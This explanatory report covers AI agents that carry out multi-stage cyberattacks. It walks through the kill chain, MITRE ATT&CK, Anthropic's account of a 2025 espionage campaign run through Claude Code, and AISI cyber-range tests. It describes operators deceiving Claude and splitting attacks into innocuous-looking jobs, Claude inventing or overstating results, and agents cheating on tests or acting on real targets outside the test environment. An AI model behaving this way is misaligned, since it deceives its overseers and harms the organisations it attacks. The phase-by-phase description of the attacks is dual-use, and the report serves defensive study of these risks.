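# AI agents that carry out multi-stage cyberattacks: the risk and the limits of existing threat frameworks

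## How cyberattacks are described, and what an AI agent is

A serious cyberattack on an organisation usually takes many steps. The attacker finds a way into the network, explores it, gains access to more powerful accounts, moves from machine to machine, and then steals data or shuts systems down. Security specialists call the whole sequence an intrusion and each phase an attack stage. For most of the history of computer networks, a person chose the steps of any intrusion that had to adapt to its target. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to work towards a goal, can now carry out many of the stages in a row and choose what to do next.

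Defenders mostly describe intrusions with two models, the kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK. Both came from studying human attackers, and it is an open question how well defenders can use either to identify the dangerous cases when software chooses the steps of an attack.

### One intrusion, from the first email to the ransomware

In 2021 a criminal group broke into the computers of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review by the consultancy PwC for the HSE's board, describes the attacker's movements almost day by day. The attacker used well-known methods and software throughout.

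On 16 March the attacker sent an HSE employee a phishing email, a deceptive message with a malicious Excel file attached. The employee opened the file two days later, which ran malicious software on the workstation. On 23 March the attacker set up a way to keep access to the workstation after a restart. On 31 March the HSE's antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware groups often use, but it did not block them because the HSE had set it only to monitor.

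The investigators found no significant activity for the next five weeks. Then, on 7 May, the attacker surveyed the network's directory of users and machines and began using accounts with administrator privileges. Between 8 and 12 May the attacker got into systems at seven hospitals. On 12 and 13 May the attacker browsed folders, bundled files into archives and visited file-sharing websites. At about one in the morning on 14 May the attacker ran Conti, a ransomware program, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can sell the victim the key. The HSE switched off all its IT systems, and many of its clinicians went back to pen and paper. Recovery took more than four months, even though the attacker released the key within a week.

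Most of these phases have standard names. Getting into the network is called initial access, moving from one compromised machine to others in the network is lateral movement, and copying data out is exfiltration. Post-compromise activity is anything the attacker does after initial access. In the Irish attack, it covers the eight weeks from 18 March.

### The kill chain

The best-known model of an intrusion as a sequence comes from three analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from American military targeting doctrine, where the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The word "chain" is there because a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. Their version for intrusions has seven stages:

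1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs a remote-access program and an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) into a deliverable file, often an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, as the Excel attachment did on 16 March.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, either through a flaw or because a user opened something.
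5. Installation: the attacker leaves a backdoor, so as to stay inside.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, which opens a channel for instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals, alters or destroys data, or uses the machine as a hop to others.

Hutchins and colleagues disputed the belief that the attacker always has the advantage. They argued that an attacker must get through every stage, while a defender can stop the attack by breaking any one of them. An attack on Ireland's Department of Health a decade later illustrates this. The department's security provider warned it of a possible attack on 13 May 2021, the day before the Conti ransomware ran, and a response team installed monitoring software on most of its machines. The attackers had already completed the earlier stages, but the department still stopped the ransomware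 on the vast majority of its systems.

The rest of the argument is that attackers reuse tools and servers because building new ones for each attempt costs too much, and that each reused part gives defenders something to recognise. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery, examined the file and found a previously unknown exploit. In March the group kept the exploit but changed the packaging and delivery route, which got them past the defences that had worked in December, but the defenders were protected by what they had learned about the exploit. By June they had defences at each stage from weaponization through to command and control. The paper states that this argument depends on defenders responding faster than attackers can change.

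The attacker in the kill chain model is a person. Hutchins and colleagues designed the model for "focused, manually operated" intrusions, rather than for the older threat of viruses and worms that spread by themselves. They wrote that the intruders have "hands on the keyboard" once the command channel opens.

The model also describes the start of an intrusion in much more detail than the end. Six of its seven stages deal with getting in and staying in. The seventh covers the Irish attacker's entire last week, which included using privileged accounts, breaking into the systems of seven hospitals, stealing files and deploying ransomware.

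### How ATT&CK is built

ATT&CK began with that later part. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, was staging mock intrusions on a section of its own corporate network, on the assumption that a real attacker would already be inside. One team imitated known intruders and another tried to catch them, and they needed a shared list of what intruders do after they get in. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), MITRE drew up the first version in September 2013, for Windows networks only, and published the catalogue in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. It now also covers the approach to a network. In version 20, released in October 2026, the Enterprise matrix, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).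 Separate matrices cover mobile phones and industrial control systems.

A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. For instance, Credential Access is the tactic of stealing account names and passwords. One technique under it is copying stored credentials out of the operating system, and its sub-techniques differ in where the credentials are stored. The most specific level is the procedure, which is exactly what a particular attacker did on a particular occasion. A technique can serve several tactics, but each sub-technique belongs to only one technique.

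MITRE's 15 Enterprise tactics are Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact. In the last week of the Irish intrusion, the attackers surveyed the directory (Discovery), entered the hospitals' systems (Lateral Movement), bundled up files (Collection), transferred them out (Exfiltration) and encrypted data (Impact).

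MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes ATT&CK's tactics as unordered and gives this as the main difference from the kill chain, whose phases come in sequence. It adds that a single intrusion need not include every tactic, because an attacker's goals change along the way. An attacker may go back and forth between Discovery and Credential Access a dozen times in an afternoon.

MITRE keeps several other kinds of entry alongside the techniques and links them together. In version 20, the Enterprise part of the catalogue has 178 groups (named attackers that security firms and governments track), 842 pieces of software that attackers use, and 57 campaigns. IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* explains that a campaign entry describes a particular run of attacks, with the group behind it and the techniques and software it used. For defenders, the Enterprise part also has 44 mitigations, and 703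 detection strategies that each outline how to spot a technique from the traces it leaves. Most of the material comes from public reports of real incidents, so a behaviour generally enters the catalogue after someone has caught an attacker doing it and published the details.

### How an event gets its number

To classify the email of 16 March, an analyst first asks what the attacker wanted from it. The attacker wanted a way into the network, so the tactic is Initial Access. The method was phishing, which is technique T1566. Phishing has four sub-techniques, and the one for a malicious file attached to an email is T1566.001, Spearphishing Attachment. The employee opened the file two days later, which falls under a different technique, User Execution, so the analyst records at least two entries for this one trick.

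Readers can use the number to look up everything else MITRE has collected on the technique. MITRE's *Phishing* (2020), the page for T1566.001, gives as examples the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply and well over a hundred other cases of groups and malicious programs that used the technique. It also lists seven mitigations, including staff training and blocking unusual attachment types. The detection strategy for Windows looks for a short series of events: an email arrives, its attachment is saved to the disk, an Office program starts another program that it normally would not, and the machine makes an outside connection. Most of these events are routine in any office, but seeing them together is suspicious.

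Shared numbers also let people who have never met compare attacks. Eleven days after the ransomware ran in Ireland, the US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3 (2021), sent American hospitals a note on Conti with a table of ATT&CK numbers. The first row was T1190, entry through a flaw in a public-facing internet application. A hospital that had trained its staff to distrust attachments could quickly see that Conti had another way in.

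### Who uses ATT&CK, and for what

*Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes how intelligence analysts, threat hunters (who search networks for intruders that no alarm has caught) and incident responders use ATT&CK's terms to talk to one another. Organisations also map their lists of security controls to ATT&CK's techniques. According to MITRE (2026), ATT&CK's users range from small organisations to the ten largest American companies. AI developers also use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mapped the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity onto the catalogue.

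Strom and colleagues list the main uses. A company can practise defending against a particular group by imitating the techniques on that group's page. It can write detection rules for behaviour, which is harder for an attacker to change than a file name or a server address. It can go through the matrix, mark the techniques it would fail to notice, and spend money on detecting those. It can also use the matrix to compare security products before buying one.

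The same document warns against treating the matrix as a checklist. For example, ATT&CK lists looking up a computer's network settings as a technique because intruders do it to learn about the network. Support technicians also do it many times a day, so an alarm on every instance would overwhelm analysts. Strom and colleagues also advise against naming a culprit from techniques alone, since many groups use the same ones. A technique number identifies only a kind of action, so analysts need context to determine who took it and whether it was malicious.

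### What an AI agent is

Orchestration is the work of choosing, ordering and linking the steps of an operation, as distinct from performing any one of them. On 11 May 2021, an attacker tried many times to log in at one of the Irish hospitals and failed. The investigators think the attacker then got in through a known software flaw that the hospital had not yet patched. Switching to that flaw after the failed logins would be an example of orchestration.

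A language model on its own cannot orchestrate anything, because it only takes in text and produces text. When a user asks how to get a job done, the model suggests a list of steps that the user must carry out. As Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, "you become its hands". The model also receives only the information that the user remembers to report back.

An AI agent closes that gap with a loop. Someone gives the model a goal, and the model outputs a request for an action, such as a network scan, in a fixed format that a program can read. The program runs the scan and returns the result to the model as text. The model uses the result to pick the next action, and the cycle repeats until the model judges that the goal has been reached or something stops it. If a login fails, the failure becomes part of the input for the model's next choice, much as it informed the next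 choice of the person trying to get into the Irish hospital.

Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, divide an agentic AI system into five parts: the model, a memory that lasts from one step to the next, the tools, the environment in which the tools act, and a person who may set goals, correct the agent or approve decisions. Memory is important in an attack because intrusions can be long, and a password found in the first week may open a server in the fifth. Li and Zhu write that memory also helps in defence, where an agent can connect an unusual login today to reconnaissance months earlier.

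The code and tools around the model make up the scaffold. The scaffold runs the loop, stores the memory and connects the tools. It can also divide a large job among several copies of a model, so that one scouts while another tries passwords. How far an agent gets therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

Connecting AI applications to outside systems used to be tedious because each pairing usually needed its own code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024, is a common standard for these connections. The owner of a tool writes a small program, called an MCP server, that describes the tool in the protocol's format and carries out requests. Any application that follows the protocol can then use the tool. A year after the release, there were more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context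 Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, calls MCP the standard way to connect agents to tools and data. The protocol is general-purpose, so it can link a model to a calendar or to a network scanner.

Software that attacks without a human operator long predates AI agents. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world from machine to machine without anyone steering them, and PwC considered the HSE lucky that the Conti program in its network could not do the same. But a worm follows the instructions its author wrote, and it fails on machines those instructions do not fit. In 2011, Hutchins and colleagues could treat automatic and adaptive attacks as separate problems because adapting took a person, whereas an AI agent can change its plan while running automatically.

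### Attacks on AI, with AI and by AI

News reports use "AI cyberattack" for several things. In some cases, the AI system is the target. An attacker may tamper with a model's training data or hide instructions in a document that a company's AI assistant will read. The attacker may not use any AI. MITRE has a separate catalogue for these attacks, ATLAS, which its Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes as covering tactics and techniques against "AI-enabled systems".

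In an AI-assisted attack, a human attacker uses AI but still decides each step. If the attacker in the Irish case had asked a chatbot to draft the email of 16 March and done everything else by hand, the attack would have been AI-assisted. The chatbot might have made the email more convincing or saved an hour's work, but the attacker would still have had to read every result and decide what to do next.

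In an autonomous attack, the agent decides most of the steps. Suppose that on 7 May the attacker had handed the foothold to an agent, told it to find and copy patient records, and come back the next morning. The agent would have chosen which machines to try, which accounts to use and what to do when a login failed. It might well have used the same techniques as the human attacker, and an analyst would then have given them the same ATT&CK numbers.

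"Most" is open to interpretation because human involvement varies. A person nearly always picks the target and may approve a few of the riskier actions, but the same scaffold can run with a person checking every action or none. Li and Zhu call this adjustable autonomy and recommend it for defenders, whose agents would handle routine work alone and refer serious decisions to a human. Attackers can also adjust the level of autonomy, even during an operation, so a single intrusion may be AI-assisted at first and autonomous later.

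## How an AI agent links attack stages: the 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts and warned affected organisations. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had been using the agent to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes each phase of the operation and shows how the agent used the results of one attack stage in the next.

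In the report, Anthropic describes the misuse of its own product, relying largely on usage records that outsiders cannot see. Two employees have added details. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, answered questions for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave testimony to Congress in December 2025 that appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

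### Operators, scaffold, model and tools

People built the scaffold before the attacks began, and Klein called this the hardest part of the system. An operator then entered a target, clicked a button and came back at certain points to review the work and approve the next step.

The scaffold divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for flaws, testing a password or extracting data, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. It tracked each attack's progress, moved the attack from one phase to the next and combined the results of different sessions. One copy's findings affected what the scaffold requested next.

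Claude did the work in each job. It read scan results, picked out possible weaknesses, wrote code to test them and reported what it found.

The tools were mostly open-source programs for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They included network scanners and password crackers. MCP servers connected the tools to Claude. One server ran commands on remote machines, another controlled a web browser, and others analysed code or confirmed that an exploit had worked. According to Anthropic, the group relied very little on custom attack software and mainly wrote code to connect these parts.

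Anthropic's account is less clear about how the orchestration was split between the scaffold and the model. It describes Claude as an "orchestration system" that broke attacks into tasks, then in the next paragraph as an "execution engine" inside a larger system whose own logic tracked the attack and managed the phases. Both descriptions could be right, because the operators used some copies of Claude as orchestrators and others as agents working under them. If the scaffold's builders fixed the order of the phases in advance, Claude only had to choose steps within each phase. If Claude chose the order too, it did much more of what a human intruder does. Anthropic did not publish the scaffold's code or the operators' instructions, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

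Dividing the work also helped to hide the attack, since a single scan or password check looks the same in an authorised test. The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work as well.

### From a target to a foothold

Anthropic divides the operation into six phases. In the first, a human operator, with almost no input from Claude, chose a target such as a technology company, financial institution, chemical manufacturer or government agency. The operator gave the target to the scaffold, which turned it into reconnaissance jobs for Claude and could do this for several targets at once.

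The second phase was reconnaissance. Claude used the browser and other tools to list the target's systems, study how users logged in and look for weaknesses. It kept a separate record for each target and catalogued hundreds of services across them. No one told it which system to examine next. It then gave the operator a list of its findings. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not start penetration testing until a person had reviewed that list.

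In the third phase, Claude looked for a weakness it could exploit. In an example Anthropic gives, Claude used what it had learned about the target to identify a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. It researched the flaw, wrote code to exploit it, confirmed that the code worked and produced a report. The operator read the report and approved the attack. Claude then used the exploit to get in and began listing the services it could reach from inside. Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator for two to ten minutes.

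Claude had already tested the exploit when the operator saw the report, so the operator was deciding whether to approve an attack that seemed to work. In Anthropic's example, Claude then went from initial access to exploring the internal network without stopping for another approval, so one human decision covered two attack stages.

### From the foothold to the stolen data

The fourth phase began once Claude had a foothold in the network and the operator's permission to continue. Claude collected login details from internal services and configuration files, then tried them on other systems in the network to learn which ones worked where and how much access each gave. It used the results to map the network and choose which systems to try next.

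This phase shows most clearly how an agent links stages. A password stolen in one stage lets the attacker start another by moving to a new machine, which may hold passwords to more machines. Claude both kept track of the accounts and systems and tried the combinations, work that a person would otherwise have to do by hand.

Anthropic's account of the human role here is not quite consistent. In its description of the phase, people only reviewed the stolen login details and approved access to particularly sensitive systems. In its overview of the operation, people authorised the use of stolen login details for lateral movement, and Anthropic does not limit this to sensitive systems. In the first version, Claude made many more of the moves without human approval.

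The fifth phase was collection, in which Anthropic found that Claude acted most autonomously. In Anthropic's second timed example, Claude used stolen login details to enter a database and work out its structure. It extracted account details and scrambled passwords, identified the most powerful accounts and created a backdoor account. It then downloaded the results, sorted them by intelligence value and wrote a summary. This took two to six hours. The operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving the final list of data to take.

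Here, too, Claude had already created the backdoor and downloaded the results to what Anthropic calls a "local system" before anyone gave approval. Anthropic does not say where that system was, so it is unclear whether the data had left the victim's network by then. Elsewhere, the company says the operator's final decision was about how much to exfiltrate and what to keep.

Anthropic calls the sixth phase documentation, although it ran throughout the operation. Claude kept files on the services it discovered, the login details it collected, the data it extracted and the progress of the attack. With these files, an attack could resume days later without anyone reconstructing what had happened, and a new operator could take over. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its continuing access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

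### What the numbers measure

The group targeted about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not give an exact number. Some coverage confused targets with breaches, and CyberScoop's article opens by saying that Anthropic had reported at least 30 breaches.

The best-known estimate is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In its full report, Anthropic applies this figure to "tactical work", meaning the hands-on steps of the attacks, and estimates that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It based the estimate on the operation's speed, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. In written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham described the 80 to 90 percent as a share of the campaign's tasks. He said that in the remaining tasks, people reviewed Claude's results and directed the models.

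Claude's share of the work depends on whether one counts tasks, effort or time. A list of tasks could give a routine scan the same weight as the decision to break into a government agency. In Anthropic's two timed examples, the operator contributed only about 3 to 5 percent of the combined hours, if the operator's shortest times are paired with Claude's shortest and the longest with the longest. The estimate appears to leave out the work of building the scaffold, since it describes activity during the attacks. It is reasonable evidence that Claude carried out most of the steps, but it does not measure how much each decision mattered.

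Speed was part of Anthropic's evidence. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person to be typing each one. (A shorter post published with the report originally said thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.) But an ordinary script can also send requests that quickly, so speed alone cannot show that the model was choosing the steps. Anthropic also found that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out as text. The company inferred that Claude was analysing stolen information itself, rather than writing explanations for a person to act on. This bears more directly on who was doing the analysis, but it is still indirect evidence.

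In the same post, Anthropic estimated that people had to intervene at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. The full report lists three kinds of decision: moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen login details to move through the network, and choosing what data to take. Each of these steps makes an operation more intrusive or more likely to attract attention. The low count means the operators were seldom needed, but they still controlled some of the most serious choices.

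Klein and Graham both compared the operation to the work of about ten people. Graham described it as a ten-person team under one human operator and called the number a preliminary estimate. Neither explained how Anthropic arrived at it.

People have disagreed about what to call this kind of operation. Republican members of Congress called it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the title of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), while Graham told them it was "largely autonomous". Anthropic's description fits an autonomous attack, because Claude seems to have chosen most of the steps between approvals, though Klein said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Anthropic contrasts it with a "vibe hacking" case it found in June 2025, in which people directed the intrusions throughout.

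### What the agent got wrong

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, according to Anthropic. It claimed to have obtained login details that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed. Anthropic did not publish an error rate.

Errors like these do more damage in a chain than in a single task, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If Claude wrongly records that a password opens a database, its map of the network is wrong, and any plan based on that map may fail. An invented password is discovered quickly because it fails as soon as someone tries it, but someone has to know or check what is public to recognise that a supposedly secret document is already public.

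The operators also relied on Claude's reports when approving the next phase, so an operator who trusted a report could approve a plan based on something Claude had made up. Anthropic concluded that the group had to check all of Claude's claimed results carefully, which made the operation less effective. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the timed examples, because carefully validating several hours' work would probably take longer than the two to ten minutes spent on each review. The operators may have done more checking outside those reviews, in which case humans did a larger share of the work than the examples suggest. Or they may have checked too little and accepted some failures.

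Graham listed the need for human approval as a separate limitation from unreliable results. A spy agency might want to decide for itself which systems to enter and what to steal, even if its agent never made a mistake. A more accurate model would need less checking, but the attackers might still keep the approvals.

### What security researchers doubted

The most common complaint in November 2025 was that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are traces of a particular attack, such as the attacker's tools or the addresses of their computers. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that other organisations use these indicators to search their own systems for signs of the same attack. Without them, an organisation could not tell from the report whether GTG-1002 had attacked it too. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher,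 wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report."

The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected similar criticism. An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn pointed out that a threat report would normally list ATT&CK techniques and the names of the tools involved, and that hardly anything in this one could be verified. Other companies had shown that more disclosure was possible. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity published techniques and indicators for a suspected China-linked group using language models, and OpenAI mapped malicious uses of its models to ATT&CK.

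Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This answers the charge that Anthropic kept the evidence to itself, but the sharing did not help organisations outside those agreements. SC Media said that evidence such as statements from victims, confirmation by governments and analysis by independent researchers would strengthen confidence in the account, but that its absence from the first disclosure did not make the claims false. MITRE has since given the campaign its own entry in ATT&CK.

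Researchers also doubted the 80 to 90 percent figure. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported the view that Anthropic had inflated the AI's role and played down the human one. Dan Tentler questioned why attackers could get a model to comply 90 percent of the time when other users cannot. Murray was also sceptical because Claude Code seemed to have worked more reliably for the attackers than it usually does.

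These objections rest partly on a misreading of the figure, which measures Claude's share of the work. Claude could have done nearly all of the work while failing at much of it. Murray himself suggested that invented results might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. The doubt about how much the people did is harder to answer. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but listed open questions, including which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. Graham repeated the percentage to Congress a month later without a breakdown that would answer those questions.

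*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* argues that a few successes among dozens of attempts undercut the claim of a dangerous new capability. Whether they do depends on what the group would have achieved without AI. A few intrusions from 30 attempts would be a poor result for a large team working by hand, but perhaps a good one for an operator who spent minutes on each approval. Anthropic did not compare the campaign with the group's earlier operations.

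Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives or its identification of the attackers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. That accusation concerns Anthropic's motives and does not change the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to notice them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Graham said they used Claude because American models were the most advanced. As evidence of a Chinese connection, Anthropic cited the group's choice of targets, its network infrastructure, and working hours that followed the Chinese working day, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

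The objection with the widest implications was that the techniques were not new. Beaumont described them as "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Daniel Card, another security professional, complained that attackers were already using simple scripts to get into organisations because so many organisations had weak passwords and unpatched servers. If that is right, defenders gain more from fixing those faults than from worrying about AI.

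Anthropic agrees about the techniques. Graham told Congress that the campaign used existing methods and produced no fundamentally new ones. But Anthropic disagrees that this makes the operation less important. It is worried by the use of common tools because this suggests that other groups could do the same without developing their own attack software. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter who testified alongside Graham, also thought that the orchestration had changed rather than any single technique.

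Beaumont's point still matters in practice, because a network scan can set off the same alarm whether a person or an agent starts it. But defenders cannot tell from an alarm for one tool that the same agent will use the result to choose its next step, perhaps within seconds. Anthropic did not report whether any of the victims' existing alarms went off, which would have been the most direct evidence of how well familiar defences worked against the campaign.

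## How far AI agents get in test attacks

The 2025 campaign is poor evidence of how reliable AI agents are, since Anthropic published neither an error rate nor the number of attempts. Tests on simulated networks provide some of the missing evidence, because testers can give several models the same attack, run it many times and record where each attempt stops.

### Why long chains are hard

Suppose an agent must succeed at n stages in turn to complete an intrusion, and it succeeds at each stage with probability p, whatever happened before. Its chance of completing the intrusion is then p^n. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success at each stage would complete a ten-stage intrusion about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10) and a 32-stage intrusion about 3 percent of the time.

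Retrying failed stages makes an agent much more likely to complete an attack. If the agent can try each stage twice, the probability that it fails a stage falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. That raises p to 0.99 and the chance of completing ten stages to about 90 percent, with roughly one extra try over the whole intrusion. Restarting from the beginning helps much less. Two complete attempts at 35 percent each give only a 58 percent chance that at least one succeeds. An agent therefore benefits greatly from keeping records that let it resume where it failed, and Claude kept such records in the 2025 campaign.

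Most of the assumptions behind these figures don't hold in real intrusions. For example, some stages are harder than others. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of completing each of nine stages and a 30 percent chance of completing the tenth, it completes the whole chain about 27 percent of the time. Even perfect performance on the nine easy stages would raise that only to 30 percent.

The retry figure also assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. That is reasonable after a dropped connection, but an agent that lacks the skill for a stage will probably fail again for the same reason. If every failure were like this, retries would add nothing and the chance would stay at 35 percent. The agent also has to notice that it has failed before it can retry. In 2025, Claude sometimes reported success when it had failed, and newer models still have related faults. In its system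 card (a safety report on a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that the model, when used for the company's own research, often states guesses as facts when it could easily check them, and sometimes keeps repeating actions that are not working.

The formula p^n can underestimate an agent's chance of success because it assumes that the intrusion follows a single path. A real network may offer several routes to the same data, and an agent that fails on one can try another.

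Defenders can lower the agent's chances by detecting the attack. Suppose a failed try has a 50 percent chance of raising an alarm that ends the intrusion. The agent then passes a stage if its first try works (0.9), or if the first fails unnoticed and the second works (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045). Its chance of success is 94.5 percent per stage and about 57 percent over ten stages, compared with 90 percent if no failure raises an alarm. If every failure ends the intrusion, the chance over ten stages falls back to 35 percent. Successful actions can also set off alarms, which would lower all of these figures.

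### From single puzzles to whole networks

Many tests of AI hacking measure one skill at a time. In a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a large set of these challenges at four difficulty levels. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at that level 73 percent of the time. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks.

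AISI also measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then well exceeded that trend. The estimate is weakened by limited data, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the test set is now too easy to show the model's limit.

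High scores on separate puzzles correspond to a high p, but they don't measure how well an agent can link the stages. A cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks, measures this more directly. The agent has to find the machines on the network, break into one, and use what it learns there to reach the next.

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Several steps may belong to one attack stage. The agent starts with access to the network. A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. In early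 2026, AISI published a first study of seven models on the two ranges, and it has tested new models on them since.

### Results on "The Last Ones"

For the April 2026 results, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so this budget limits how long an agent can keep working. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts at the full budget. Four slightly older models had five each. AISI stopped the two oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 10 million tokens.

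Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished in six of ten. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, not the industrial part. AISI points out that a model's abilities can therefore increase sharply without a new release.

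In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the test attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two best finished six and seven times in ten. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, finishing eight times in ten, according to *It was in the system card*, a blog post that quotes AISI's findings from the model's system card.

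| Model | Reported | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | CAISI |
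| Claude Opus 5, early version | July 2026 | – | 8 of 10 | *It was in the system card* |

With only ten attempts, a model that finishes three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so chance could explain many of the differences in the table. Chance is less likely to explain the overall rise, since no model had finished before April and several were finishing more than half the time by July.

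If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising the success rate per step from 96.3 to 99.3 percent would increase complete runs from three in ten to eight in ten. In practice, some steps seem to be much harder than others. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a stall alone does not show whether a model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or cannot keep a long plan going.

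Kimi K3's results show that a model can complete a long attack on a weak network without being good at the hardest kind of exploit writing. Kimi K3 got through all 32 steps of the corporate network once. The joint evaluation also used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks in which a model receives a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and tries to build a working exploit. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's own choosing. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

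Kimi K3 is also important because Moonshot AI announced that it would publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by the end of July. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot ban a user as Anthropic did in 2025. The first success by such a model came about three months after AISI reported the first success by any model. For the July comparison, the testers switched off the closed American models' safeguards, so those scores measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

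Some agents may also be less capable than their successes suggest. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches its goal by exploiting a quirk of the test has not shown that it could reach that goal in a company's network. In one routine test, agents took action against real people and organisations outside the test environment.

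### What more computing power buys

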